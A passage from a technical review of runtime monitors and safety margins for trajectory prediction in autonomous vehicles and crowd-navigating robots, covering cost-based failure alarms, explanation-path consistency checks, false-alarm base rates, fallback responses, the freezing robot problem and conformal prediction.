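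In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) look for road users who behave oddly. They trained a transformer on NGSIM scenes of a car and up to six neighbours to predict 2.5 seconds of movement from the previous 2.5. Each prediction error is a weighted sum of the errors in position and speed, and a scene's score is its largest single error. A standard outlier-detection algorithm then flags the most extreme scenes, with the expected share of outliers set in advance at 15%.

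The score can be computed without scene labels but, like CUSUM, it requires the observed outcome. Lyu and colleagues apply the score to recordings to find scenes for simulation and testing, and leave live use for future work.

The method flagged 2,832 scenes. Two simpler methods missed 388 of these: a rule that flags any scene with less than 1.5 seconds to a possible collision, and the same outlier algorithm applied to distances, speeds and accelerations. In one of the 388, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, although the two never came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

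It is less certain that such scenes are dangerous. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with how sharply vehicles closed in on each other and −0.24 with the shortest time to collision. Lyu and colleagues consider weak correlations natural, because the standard measures cover only two vehicles at a time and miss risks that involve several. They may be right, but without crashes or human ratings to check against, a low correlation could equally mean that many flagged scenes were harmless.

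The score also measures how much behaviour differs from one particular predictor's output, which is not quite the same as how odd the behaviour is. The red-light runner in the opening section would get a low score because a good predictor predicts that behaviour, and the ordinary pedestrian at the kerb could get a high one.

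## Alarms limited to errors that endanger the plan

An alarm that reacts to every large prediction error will often go off for errors that don't affect the car. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, Conference on Robot Learning, 2022) presents a monitor that tries to avoid this by raising an alarm only when events turn out worse for the ego vehicle than its planner had predicted.

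### From a wrong path to a higher cost

The planner in their tests gives every candidate path a cost, a weighted sum of seven penalties. These include penalties for a short time to collision, closeness to other road users, discomfort and distance from the goal. The monitor uses the same costs.

The predictor draws M possible futures for each road user. For each future and each half-second step, the software calculates the cost that the ego vehicle would incur. Sorted from lowest to highest, these M costs show the range of outcomes the planner was prepared for. When the moment arrives, the software recalculates the cost from everyone's actual position. It raises an alarm if

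c* ≥ ĉ(M − n)

Here c* is the actual cost and ĉ(M − n) is the predicted cost in position M − n of the sorted list. With n = 0, an alarm requires the actual cost to be at least as high as every predicted cost. If a driver cuts in and the predictor gave that a fair probability, the list already contains high costs, so there is no alarm.

The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner already computes the sampled futures and most of the costs. It can also react half a second after a forecast, whereas a monitor of average error has to wait until the forecast horizon ends.

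### Two errors of two metres

Suppose the ego vehicle has a car behind it and a pedestrian ahead, close to its path. For simplicity, let each road user's cost be 10 / (1 + d), where d is the distance in metres from that road user to the stretch of road that the ego vehicle occupies now or will cover in the next three seconds.

| | Car behind | Pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance (range of samples) | 15 m (14 to 16 m) | 2 m (1 to 3 m) |
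| Predicted costs | 0.59 to 0.67 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Actual distance | 17 m | 0 m |
| Prediction error | 2 m | 2 m |
| Actual cost | 0.56 | 10 |
| Alarm for errors above 1.5 m | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm for unfamiliar scenes | No | No |
| Alarm for costs above the predicted range | No | Yes |

A monitor that tracks prediction errors, as CUSUM does, responds the same way to the pedestrian in the car's path and the car that has dropped back. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes raises no alarm in either case, because the training data contain thousands of such streets. Only the cost-based monitor distinguishes the two cases.

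But if the car behind were two metres closer than predicted instead, its cost would be 0.71. That is barely higher than before but above every predicted cost, so the alarm would go off. The rule depends only on the rank of the actual cost, not on how dangerous the situation is. Farid and colleagues found such false alarms in normal driving, when other road users were very close and the forecasts had little spread. Forecasts with a wide spread led to missed alarms, because a high cost could then fall within the range of predicted costs.

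### What the guarantee covers

A limited number of samples gives only a rough idea of where the highest predicted costs begin. The guarantee limits this sampling error. Let p be the share of predicted outcomes that counts as abnormally costly, for instance the worst 5%. If the samples are independent draws from the predictor's own distribution, then

false-alarm rate ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

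C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. The limit on the rate of missed detections is 1 minus the right-hand side, so the two limits always add up to 1. With 59 samples and n = 0, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, but the limit on misses is 95.2%, which is too high to be useful. With n = 6, the limit on misses falls to 2.7% and the limit on false alarms rises to 97.3%. Farid and colleagues attribute this trade-off to their mathematical analysis, since the detector did well on both measures in practice.

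The guarantee needs no test recordings and does not assume that the predictor is accurate. However, it defines "false alarm" and "miss" only relative to the predictor's own range of costs. An outcome in the worst 5% of that range may be harmless, and a dangerous one may lie outside the worst 5%. In the tests, a setting designed to miss at most 5% missed 13.9% of the errors that people considered harmful.

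### Tests in simulation and on recordings

The main test used 260 scenes from nuPlan in which simulated road users reacted to the car. Trajectron++ made the forecasts. The researchers labelled 2,568 forecasts from plots of predicted and actual paths, without seeing the costs, and judged 3.5% harmful.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the predicted range | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
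| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the actual position | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The two degradation tests also use the planner's costs, but they test for a statistically significant rise. The reachability monitor checks whether a collision would be possible if the other road user tried to cause one. The likelihood monitor does not use the plan and performed by far the worst, which supports judging errors by their consequences. The researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the same labelled data, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low.

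For the cost-based monitor, these rates imply about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms were correct.

The other test used 3,890 forecasts from recordings of human drivers in nuPlan and nuScenes. None of these drives was unsafe, and the test had no labels for calculating error rates. Two versions of the cost-based monitor flagged 5.4% and 6.4% of the forecasts, compared with 17.4% for time to collision and 58.5% for likelihood. In one flagged scene, the predictor predicted that a pedestrian at a crosswalk would stand still, but the person moved quickly towards the car. The test used the planner's cost as a stand-in for the cost a human driver minimises, which is unknown.

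### The planner's blind spots

A monitor that relies on the planner's cost cannot detect a danger that the cost leaves out. In Farid and colleagues' planner, the time-to-collision penalty treats every vehicle as a circle with a radius of one metre. If two cars 4.5 metres long were touching bumper to bumper, the calculation would still give a gap of 2.5 metres. If a planner has no penalty for passing a stopped school bus, driving past one does not increase the cost or trigger an alarm. Perception errors have the same effect, because the "actual" cost is calculated from the software's estimate of where everyone is.

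In the tests, the monitor found 92% of the forecast errors that human labellers considered harmful, even though the labellers did not see the planner's costs. The costs therefore matched human judgement fairly well in ordinary traffic. The tests provide little evidence about rare situations that neither the planner's designers nor the test scenes included.

The monitor also depends on the predictor it checks. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, ran a predictor trained on nuScenes in a simulator where people drove differently, and Farid and colleagues' monitor flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar traffic made the predicted costs systematically wrong. The length of the scenes may also have contributed. If a single alarm in 20 seconds was enough to flag a scene, 40 independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 8.4%,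 would flag 97% of harmless scenes.

Their alternative is regret, which compares what the car did with the best action it could have taken, given how others actually moved:

regret = maxₐ P(a | what others did) − P(action taken | what others did)

P is the probability that the planner would choose an action if it knew in advance how everyone would move. Regret is high only if a wrong forecast led to a clearly worse decision. Only about 35% of the scenes with the largest displacement errors were also among those with the highest regret. Retraining the predictor on the 20 highest-regret scenes cut collision cost in difficult test scenes by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes, but there were only three difficult test scenes.

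Regret does not depend on the original forecast, but it still uses the planner's preferences and the car's perception, so flaws in either can still hide prediction errors. It also can be calculated only after the outcome is known, and the researchers used it to select training data, not to raise live alarms.

A monitor with its own sensors and its own criteria for danger would be more independent. But *Certified Control* (2021) argues that if such a monitor is simple enough to verify, its simplified view of the road will make it either miss hazards or intervene unnecessarily.

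### Comparing a path with its written reasons

An end-to-end system may output neither forecasts nor costs, but some recent ones output text describing what they are about to do. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a mismatch between this text and the planned path can reveal danger. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA driving model that produces a short explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

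People first checked 150 explanations and rejected 50, mostly for describing something the camera images did not support. In the remaining 100 cases, 26 paths did not follow the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did follow it.

The monitor gives the explanation and the path to another AI model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The best version also includes the path's distance from the centre of the lane. In one scene, the explanation described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The lane curved right, and the car moved left within it. Without the lane information, the monitor raised a false alarm.

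Alpamayo produces a new plan every 100 milliseconds, so a monitor that checks every plan has to be equally fast.

| Model that rates the agreement | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe paths | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rules) | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
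| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |

Each of the four models caught seven of the nine unsafe paths. The two missed paths agreed with their explanations, so no consistency check could have caught them. Nine paths is a small sample, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, checks plans almost as fast as they arrive but raises the most false alarms. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38, and a car moving at 10 m/s travels 37 metres before receiving the result. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary because successive plans overlap.

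The models flagged between 7 and 10 of the 15 unsafe paths in a second set, drawn from unusual or hazardous scenes. All these results assume that someone has already removed the unreliable explanations. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150 had such explanations, and a car on the road would need to recognise them automatically. Unlike the cost-based monitor, this one also does not account for consequences, and most of the mismatches it checks for are harmless.

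### Why most alarms are false

Real danger is much rarer than in these test sets. Suppose a monitor checks once per second, and one second in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one every 2.8 hours of driving. The monitor catches 95% of dangerous seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In a million seconds, or 278 hours:

| | Seconds | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

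Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. A false alarm would occur about every 100 seconds. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only five correct alarms.

An engineer can instead require two alarms in a row. Successive errors are rarely independent, but if they were, this rule would leave 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% would be correct. Yu and colleagues tried the rule with Qwen on successive plans. The share of alarms that pointed to a real mismatch rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches found fell from 88% to 60%.

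Xiong and colleagues' monitor for end-to-end planners detected only 34% to 54% of the situations in which a planned path led to a collision when it was allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It detected 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. These situations arose every 26 to 45 seconds in the planners' output, far more often than real crashes, so an even smaller share of the monitor's alarms would be correct on the road.

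### What to do after an alarm

Whether a car should act on a 0.94% chance of danger depends on the response. The simple planner from the opening section assigned a penalty of 1,000 to a collision. If every dangerous second would lead to a collision without a response, and the response always prevents it, acting on an alarm reduces the expected penalty by 0.0094 × 1,000 = 9.4. This is enough to justify gentle slowing, which has a penalty of 1, but not hard braking, which had an expected penalty of 21 in the earlier example because of the risk of a collision from behind. Hard braking becomes worthwhile after two alarms in a row, when the chance of danger is 47%. A car could therefore slow down at the first alarm and brake hard only if the alarm persists.

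The same logic should guide the choice of threshold. At their strictest setting, Yu and colleagues' monitors with lane information caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches, but 77% to 88% of the alarms were correct. They consider this setting suitable for a drastic response such as an emergency manoeuvre, and the loosest setting suitable only for recording plans for later review. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts a system that takes over a fighter aircraft to prevent it from hitting the ground, which must almost never activate needlessly, with a lift door, which can reopen needlessly with little harm.

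Research on robot arms shows that a monitor may need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) examines a monitor that detected 88% of failures. Intervening was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

A less abrupt response is to trust the predictor less. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, compared recent forecasts with what happened over a window of up to 30 steps. They then mixed the traffic costs from a learned predictor, MTR, with those from a constant-velocity forecast:

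cost = ω × cost(MTR) + (1 − ω) × cost(constant velocity)

ω_new = 0.25 ω_old + 0.75 × 2 / (1 + eᵈ)

The weight ω is close to 1 when the error score d is close to zero. If d rises to 2, ω falls from 1 to 0.43 at the next update and to 0.29 at the one after. The planner therefore shifts gradually to the simpler forecast and back, without an alarm threshold.

In 864 simulated drives, this reduced the average crashes per drive from 1.74 to 1.06. The share of drives without a crash rose from 36% to 51%, and the car made as much progress as before. The length of the window made no significant difference, so the results do not show that a long history helps. Ullrich and colleagues also did not test constant velocity alone. Because it performs well against learned predictors elsewhere, some of the improvement may have come from using it more, whether or not the monitor triggered it at the right moments.

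Switching to a different planner is a stronger intervention. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checks each path from an end-to-end system against simple forecasts of the surrounding traffic. To allow for errors, it enlarges the space around other vehicles the further ahead the forecast extends, up to double the vehicle's size. If enough recent checks indicate a hazard, a rule-based planner takes over, and it returns control only after a series of checks that find no hazard.

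On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, this cut UniAD's collisions from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre and raised its share of successful routes from 14% to 40%. The scenes are designed to provoke mistakes, so collision rates are very high. The rule-based planner's settings treat braking at 20 m/s² as comfortable, more than twice the braking that police tests achieved on the road in Tempe, so a real car might benefit less. Takeovers scored 0.899 on a measure that weights missed hazards much more heavily than needless interventions, so a system could reach that score even if more than half of its takeovers were unnecessary.

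Stopping is the simplest response and can be very effective in simulation. In *Dual Stress* (2026), full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of 85 collisions. The study did not test the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed. On real roads, needless hard braking has injured motorcyclists behind the car. *Argus* also counts standing still in a dangerous place as a hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses conservative braking only if it finds no other path that passes a safety check.

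An alarm may also come too late for the vehicle to respond. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans two courses of action at every step, a normal one and a fallback that does not use the learned perception system. Both begin with the same movement, so the fallback is still available if an alarm comes one step later. In simulation, a drone that had to land if its vision failed slowed down before a busy road and crossed only once it had found a way to land safely on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after the failure came down on the road. For a car, the same principle would mean not entering a junction or a level crossing until there is room to stop beyond it.

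## A robot among pedestrians, with statistical bounds on error

Stopping is often an acceptable response when an autonomous car's predictions are uncertain. A small robot crossing a busy hall can stop almost at once, but if it stops whenever a collision seems possible, it may never get across. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

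### Why the robot freezes

One cause is that uncertainty grows the further ahead the robot predicts. Suppose two pedestrians are walking towards the robot, four metres apart. The robot must keep its centre at least 0.6 metres from each pedestrian's centre to avoid touching them, and forecast uncertainty adds 0.4 metres to that distance for every second ahead.

| Seconds ahead | Distance to keep from each person | Room left for the robot's centre |
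|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 | 1.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 | 2.2 m | None |

Four metres between two pedestrians is plenty of room for a robot to pass, but if the robot will reach them in four seconds, its planner finds no gap because the error margins around their predicted positions are too wide. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows how this happens with a Kalman filter. Each further step of the forecast adds uncertainty, and there are no measurements of the future to reduce it. Replanning helps because the margin for any given moment shrinks as that moment approaches.

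Trautman argues that better forecasts of each person would not solve the problem. If a row of people fills a corridor, walking 0.9 metres apart, a robot that needs a 1.2-metre gap finds no path even with perfect forecasts. The people would probably move apart to let it through, but a forecast that leaves out the robot cannot include this. Each additional person also takes up space, so a dense enough crowd leaves no free path however good the forecasts are.

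He concludes that uncertainty about individuals has little to do with freezing. This is too strong for sparse crowds, where he acknowledges that narrower forecasts can be enough. In the example with two pedestrians, uncertainty alone closed the gap. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists both growing uncertainty and missing cooperation as causes of freezing.

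### Forecasting cooperation

Trautman's remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast everyone's paths together. The method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then takes each possible combination of paths and multiplies its probability by a factor for every pair at every time step:

1 − α exp(−r² / 2h²)

r is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at a distance of 3h. This makes combinations in which two paths meet very unlikely, while those in which both parties swerve a little remain likely. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

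Trautman rejects a simpler model in which everyone yields to the robot, because a robot that counts on people to make way could be dangerous. In his model, the robot and the people both move to avoid each other. If someone keeps walking straight, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will yield, and the robot goes around them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel six metres through the customers. Overhead cameras tracked people, but the planner received data on only the five most likely to collide with the robot. About 800 attempts produced 488 complete runs. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed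 about as well as human remote operators. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot to stop it in an emergency, which probably influenced the crowd. The robot's appearance also mattered, because people can only make room for a robot they have seen. Customers hardly noticed the first version in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

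### A safety radius from past errors

The cooperative model improves the forecasts but sets no limit on how often they will be wrong. Conformal prediction provides such a limit by turning a predictor's past errors into a safety margin, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner based on this method.

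The method needs n recordings of pedestrians that played no part in training the predictor. For each recording, the engineer makes a forecast, say one second ahead, and measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position. The safety radius is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The planner draws a circle with this radius around each predicted position and keeps the robot outside it, with an allowance for the size of the bodies.

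With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error, for example 0.6 metres. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the first 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size. In 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors, so the pedestrian stays inside the circle with a probability of at least 95%.

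That probability is an average over the possible sets of 99 recordings the engineer could have collected and over all kinds of pedestrians. With only 99 recordings, the true coverage of a given radius typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. If 4% of pedestrians are running children, the circle can miss every one of them and still have 95% coverage overall.

### Twenty steps at once

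A crossing takes many steps, and the forecast could fail at any of them. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of steps. With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the failure probability at each step can be at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. The chance that the forecast fails at one or more steps is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

The smaller δ requires more data. With 99 recordings, k = ⌈100 × 0.9975⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method sets the radius to infinity and the robot has no permitted path. A finite radius requires at least 399 recordings. With exactly 399, k = 400 × 0.9975 = 399, so the radius is the largest error in the set, and a single badly forecast pedestrian can determine it. The recordings must be separate because successive moments of the same walk are not independent.

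Dividing δ also makes the circles larger than they need to be. Someone who walks faster than predicted will be ahead of the forecast after one second and still ahead after two. Adding up the failure probabilities counts this one misjudgment several times.

The robot plans a path several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Lindemann and colleagues prove that it keeps its safety distance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the planner finds a permitted path at every step. A frozen robot does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not solve the freezing problem, and the larger circles needed for many steps can make it worse.

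### Tests in simulated crowds

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, with Social LSTM as the predictor.

| | Robot and three pedestrians | Car and four pedestrians at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | ORCA | CARLA |
| Recordings for training, calibration and testing | 2,000, 2,000 and 500 | 1,000, 1,500 and 100 |
| Planning step | 1/8 s | 1/2 s |
| Number of steps that share δ = 0.05 | 20 | 30 |
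| Result | Everyone stayed inside the circles in 498 of 500 recordings | The car kept its safety distance in 99 of 100 runs |

Coverage in the first test was 99.6%, well above the guaranteed 95%, so the circles were conservative. Replanning at every step lowered the average value of the planner's objective, which penalizes fast and long movement, from 414 to 367. The paper gives no collision count for this test.

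The car's test departed from the theorem in three ways. First, each run lasted 60 steps, but the researchers divided δ by only 30 because they had few calibration recordings. Over 60 steps, the same reasoning allows a failure probability of 10% instead of 5%. By the formula, their 1,500 recordings would have been enough for 60 steps, but only with the largest error as the radius. Second, they used the smallest radius found at any time for each forecast length. Third, they let the planner break the distance rule, at a penalty, when it could find no other solution.

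Lindemann and colleagues take the single violation in 100 runs as confirmation of their theorem. That result is compatible with the 5% limit, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 5.4%. They also found that the circles for one-step-ahead forecasts contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time.

### When people react to the robot

The guarantee depends on new scenes coming from the same source as the calibration recordings. This was true in both simulations, because the same program generated all the pedestrians' paths in advance and the robot could not alter them. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

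In a real hall, the robot may drive towards someone who is predicted to walk straight on but instead steps a metre to one side, outside the 0.6-metre circle. The error is harmless if the robot has moved to the other side, but if it has moved to the same side, the two are now on a collision course, as when two people dodge the same way in a corridor. Recordings of people without a robot contain no errors of this kind.

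The cafeteria experiment suggests that a robot crossing a dense crowd depends on people making room for it. The conformal guarantee assumes that people do not respond to the robot, so it is least reliable in the crowds where the robot is most likely to freeze.

If an engineer collects the calibration recordings while the robot is driving, the errors will include people's reactions to it, but only to the way it drove at the time. If the new radius is smaller, the robot will pass closer to people, and they may react more strongly than they did in the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust version of conformal prediction, whose radius holds for every population within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration data. The engineer still has to choose that distance before knowing how people will behave.

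These limits qualify the phrase "provably safe", because a proof of safety is only as reliable as its assumptions about people. Lindemann and colleagues use the phrase for their planner, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it for planning with its two conformal methods.

### Adjusting the radius on the move

Adaptive conformal prediction does not assume that the population stays the same. It enlarges the circles after a miss and shrinks them while the forecasts hold. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied it to robots. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting circles as a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the planner can choose them. The standard update rule is

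aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(δ − mₜ)

Here δ is still the target, and aₜ is the value the robot uses in the formula for k at step t. The term mₜ is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment.

With δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and the 99 errors from before, a miss lowers a from 0.05 to 0.0405, so k rises from 95 to 96 and the radius grows to the next larger error. Each hit raises a by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss, and the rule settles at about one miss in 20 steps, whatever the people do. After five misses in a row, a is 0.0025 and k is 100. Since there are only 99 errors, the radius becomes infinite and the robot freezes.

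The guarantee concerns the share of misses over a long time. After N steps, this share differs from δ by at most

[max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ] / (γN)

With the values above, the limit is 96 / N. A ten-second crossing with eight updates per second has 80 steps, so the limit is 1.2, or 120 percentage points, which rules out nothing. It falls to one percentage point only after 9,600 steps, or 20 minutes. Setting γ to 0.1 lowers the limit for a single crossing to 13 percentage points, but then one miss makes the radius infinite for the next 11 steps.

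Even a tight limit on the average miss rate would provide little assurance about any particular moment, because easy minutes in an empty corridor can offset a run of misses at a crowded doorway. A useless rule that repeatedly set an infinite radius for 19 steps and a radius of zero for one would also miss no more than 5% of the time. The robot's own rule, like the alarms based on prediction error, can respond to a miss only after it has happened.

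A miss is not necessarily a collision, since the person may have moved away from the robot. The adaptive method is therefore a sensible way to keep the circles realistic as a crowd changes, though it cannot guarantee that the next crossing will be safe.

### Overconfident Gaussian forecasts

Predictors that output Gaussian distributions supply margins of their own, and a planner can use them without a separate set of calibration recordings if they are reliable. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested this on the ETH and UCY pedestrian datasets. They measured each error in units of the predicted spread, the Mahalanobis distance D:

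D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance D = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) measures how far a person's actual position x is from the predicted mean μ, relative to the predicted covariance Σ. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in every direction and the person is one metre from the predicted mean, D is 2. For a calibrated Gaussian forecast in two dimensions, the probability that D is at most s is 1 − exp(−s²/2). So D should be at most 1 for 39% of people, at most 2 for 86% and at most 3 for 99%.

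The study compared four neural networks, each with its standard training and with a new training objective. The table averages the observed shares over four groups of scenes.

| Predictor | Within 2 units, standard (ideal 86%) | Within 2 units, new | Within 3 units, standard (ideal 99%) | Within 3 units, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 77% | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| Social LSTM | 78% | 83% | 89% | 94% |
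| Social-STGCNN | 72% | 77% | 88% | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 62% | 85% | 77% | 96% |

With standard training, all four models were overconfident. Regions that should have missed one person in 100 missed at least one in ten. DSTIGCN, the newest of the four, had the lowest average displacement error and was the most overconfident, with regions that missed almost one person in four.

Standard training rewards a high predicted probability at the person's actual position. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that one part of this objective favours small spreads and another favours large ones, and that the network may fail to balance them. In theory the two parts balance at the true spread, so the deeper cause may be limited data or non-Gaussian errors. Non-Gaussian errors are consistent with the finding that three of the four networks captured more people within one unit than they should have. Their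 distributions were therefore too wide in the middle and too narrow at the edges.

The new objective compares the whole distribution of D² in the training data with the theoretical one, a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom:

L = β × (average gap between the two cumulative distributions) + average error of μ

The weight β sets how much calibration matters relative to accuracy. Because there are few observed distances, the method first smooths them into a continuous curve, which also lets the network learn from the gap.

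### Effect on the robot's plans

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then placed a simulated robot in 268 scenes from the recordings. Its planner had to keep 0.8 metres between the robot's centre and each person's predicted position, and to limit the estimated chance of a collision. They compared standard and new training for four networks in four groups of scenes, making 16 comparisons. The share of successful crossings was higher with the new training in ten comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The largest gain came with Social-STGCNN in the scenes from a university campus, where collisions fell from 29% to 15% of runs.

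Averaged over the 16 comparisons, the share of runs in which the robot hit someone fell from about 15% to 13%. Collisions remained this common partly because the recorded pedestrians could not step aside. The robot froze in fewer than 2% of runs with either kind of training. In 13 of the 16 comparisons it took longer to reach its goal, by up to 38% in scenes from a shopping street.

Some of the improvement may come from general caution. In the ETH scene, the new objective raised DSTIGCN's average error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, which the researchers attribute to the small dataset. Successful crossings still rose from 80% to 91%, but the robot took twice as long. A planner that simply enlarged the overconfident regions might have done as well, but the study does not include one.

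Calibration was also worse in unfamiliar scenes. When DSTIGCN was tested on a scene left out of its training data, the average gap between predicted and observed shares grew from 5.6 to 15.2 percentage points with the new objective, and from 10.9 to 19.6 with the standard one. The researchers prefer their approach to conformal prediction partly because it needs no separate calibration data. But it offers no guarantee and, like conformal prediction, depends on new scenes resembling old ones.

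### Data from a robot's own sensors

The ETH and UCY datasets were recorded by cameras looking down on the scene. A robot's sensors move with it among pedestrians, who block one another from view. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (Liu and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) tests two predictors trained on ETH and UCY, without further training, on data a robot collected on a campus in Linz, Austria. The paper's own model extends Social-STGCNN with a component that generates more varied future trajectories.

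| Predictor | ADE, ETH and UCY | ADE, robot | FDE, ETH and UCY | FDE, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 m | 0.98 m | 0.76 m | 1.55 m |
| Extended version | 0.45 m | 1.01 m | 0.60 m | 1.29 m |

These errors are measured only on the best of 20 predicted paths. Both predictors' errors roughly doubled on the robot's data. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal attribute the increase to shorter tracks, hidden pedestrians, sensor noise and irregular sampling.

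A change of this size would undo a conformal guarantee. If the errors follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and all of them double, a radius that contained 95% of people would contain only 53%.

The Linz test changed both the place and the sensors, so it cannot separate their effects. Long, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MamMA*, provide a partial check by retraining every predictor on data from the new sensors. Each error in the table is the ADE of the best of three paths, and the first column averages four ETH and UCY scenes.

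| Predictor | ETH and UCY, overhead cameras | STCrowd, fixed sensors | SiT, robot | JRDB, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.53 m | 0.68 m | 0.62 m | 0.87 m |
| SGCN | 0.41 m | 0.38 m | 0.44 m | 0.68 m |
| DSTIGCN | 0.40 m | 0.41 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| MamMA | 0.33 m | 0.27 m | 0.36 m | 0.55 m |

After retraining, SGCN, DSTIGCN and MamMA did almost as well on SiT as on the overhead recordings. On JRDB, all four predictors' errors were at least 60% higher than on the overhead recordings. Pedestrian motion recorded from a robot is therefore not always much harder to predict, and part of the gap in Linz probably came from using the models in a new place without retraining. Neither study reports results for the constant-velocity baseline, which had performed about as well as older networks on ETH and UCY.

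A robot's sensors also supply information that overhead video lacks. MamMA uses a lidar map of nearby obstacles and a label for whether each person is distracted, for example by a phone. On JRDB, every model predicted distracted people less accurately. DSTIGCN's error was 0.71 metres for all pedestrians and 0.96 for distracted ones, and MamMA's rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Distracted people are probably also the least likely to notice a robot and make way for it.

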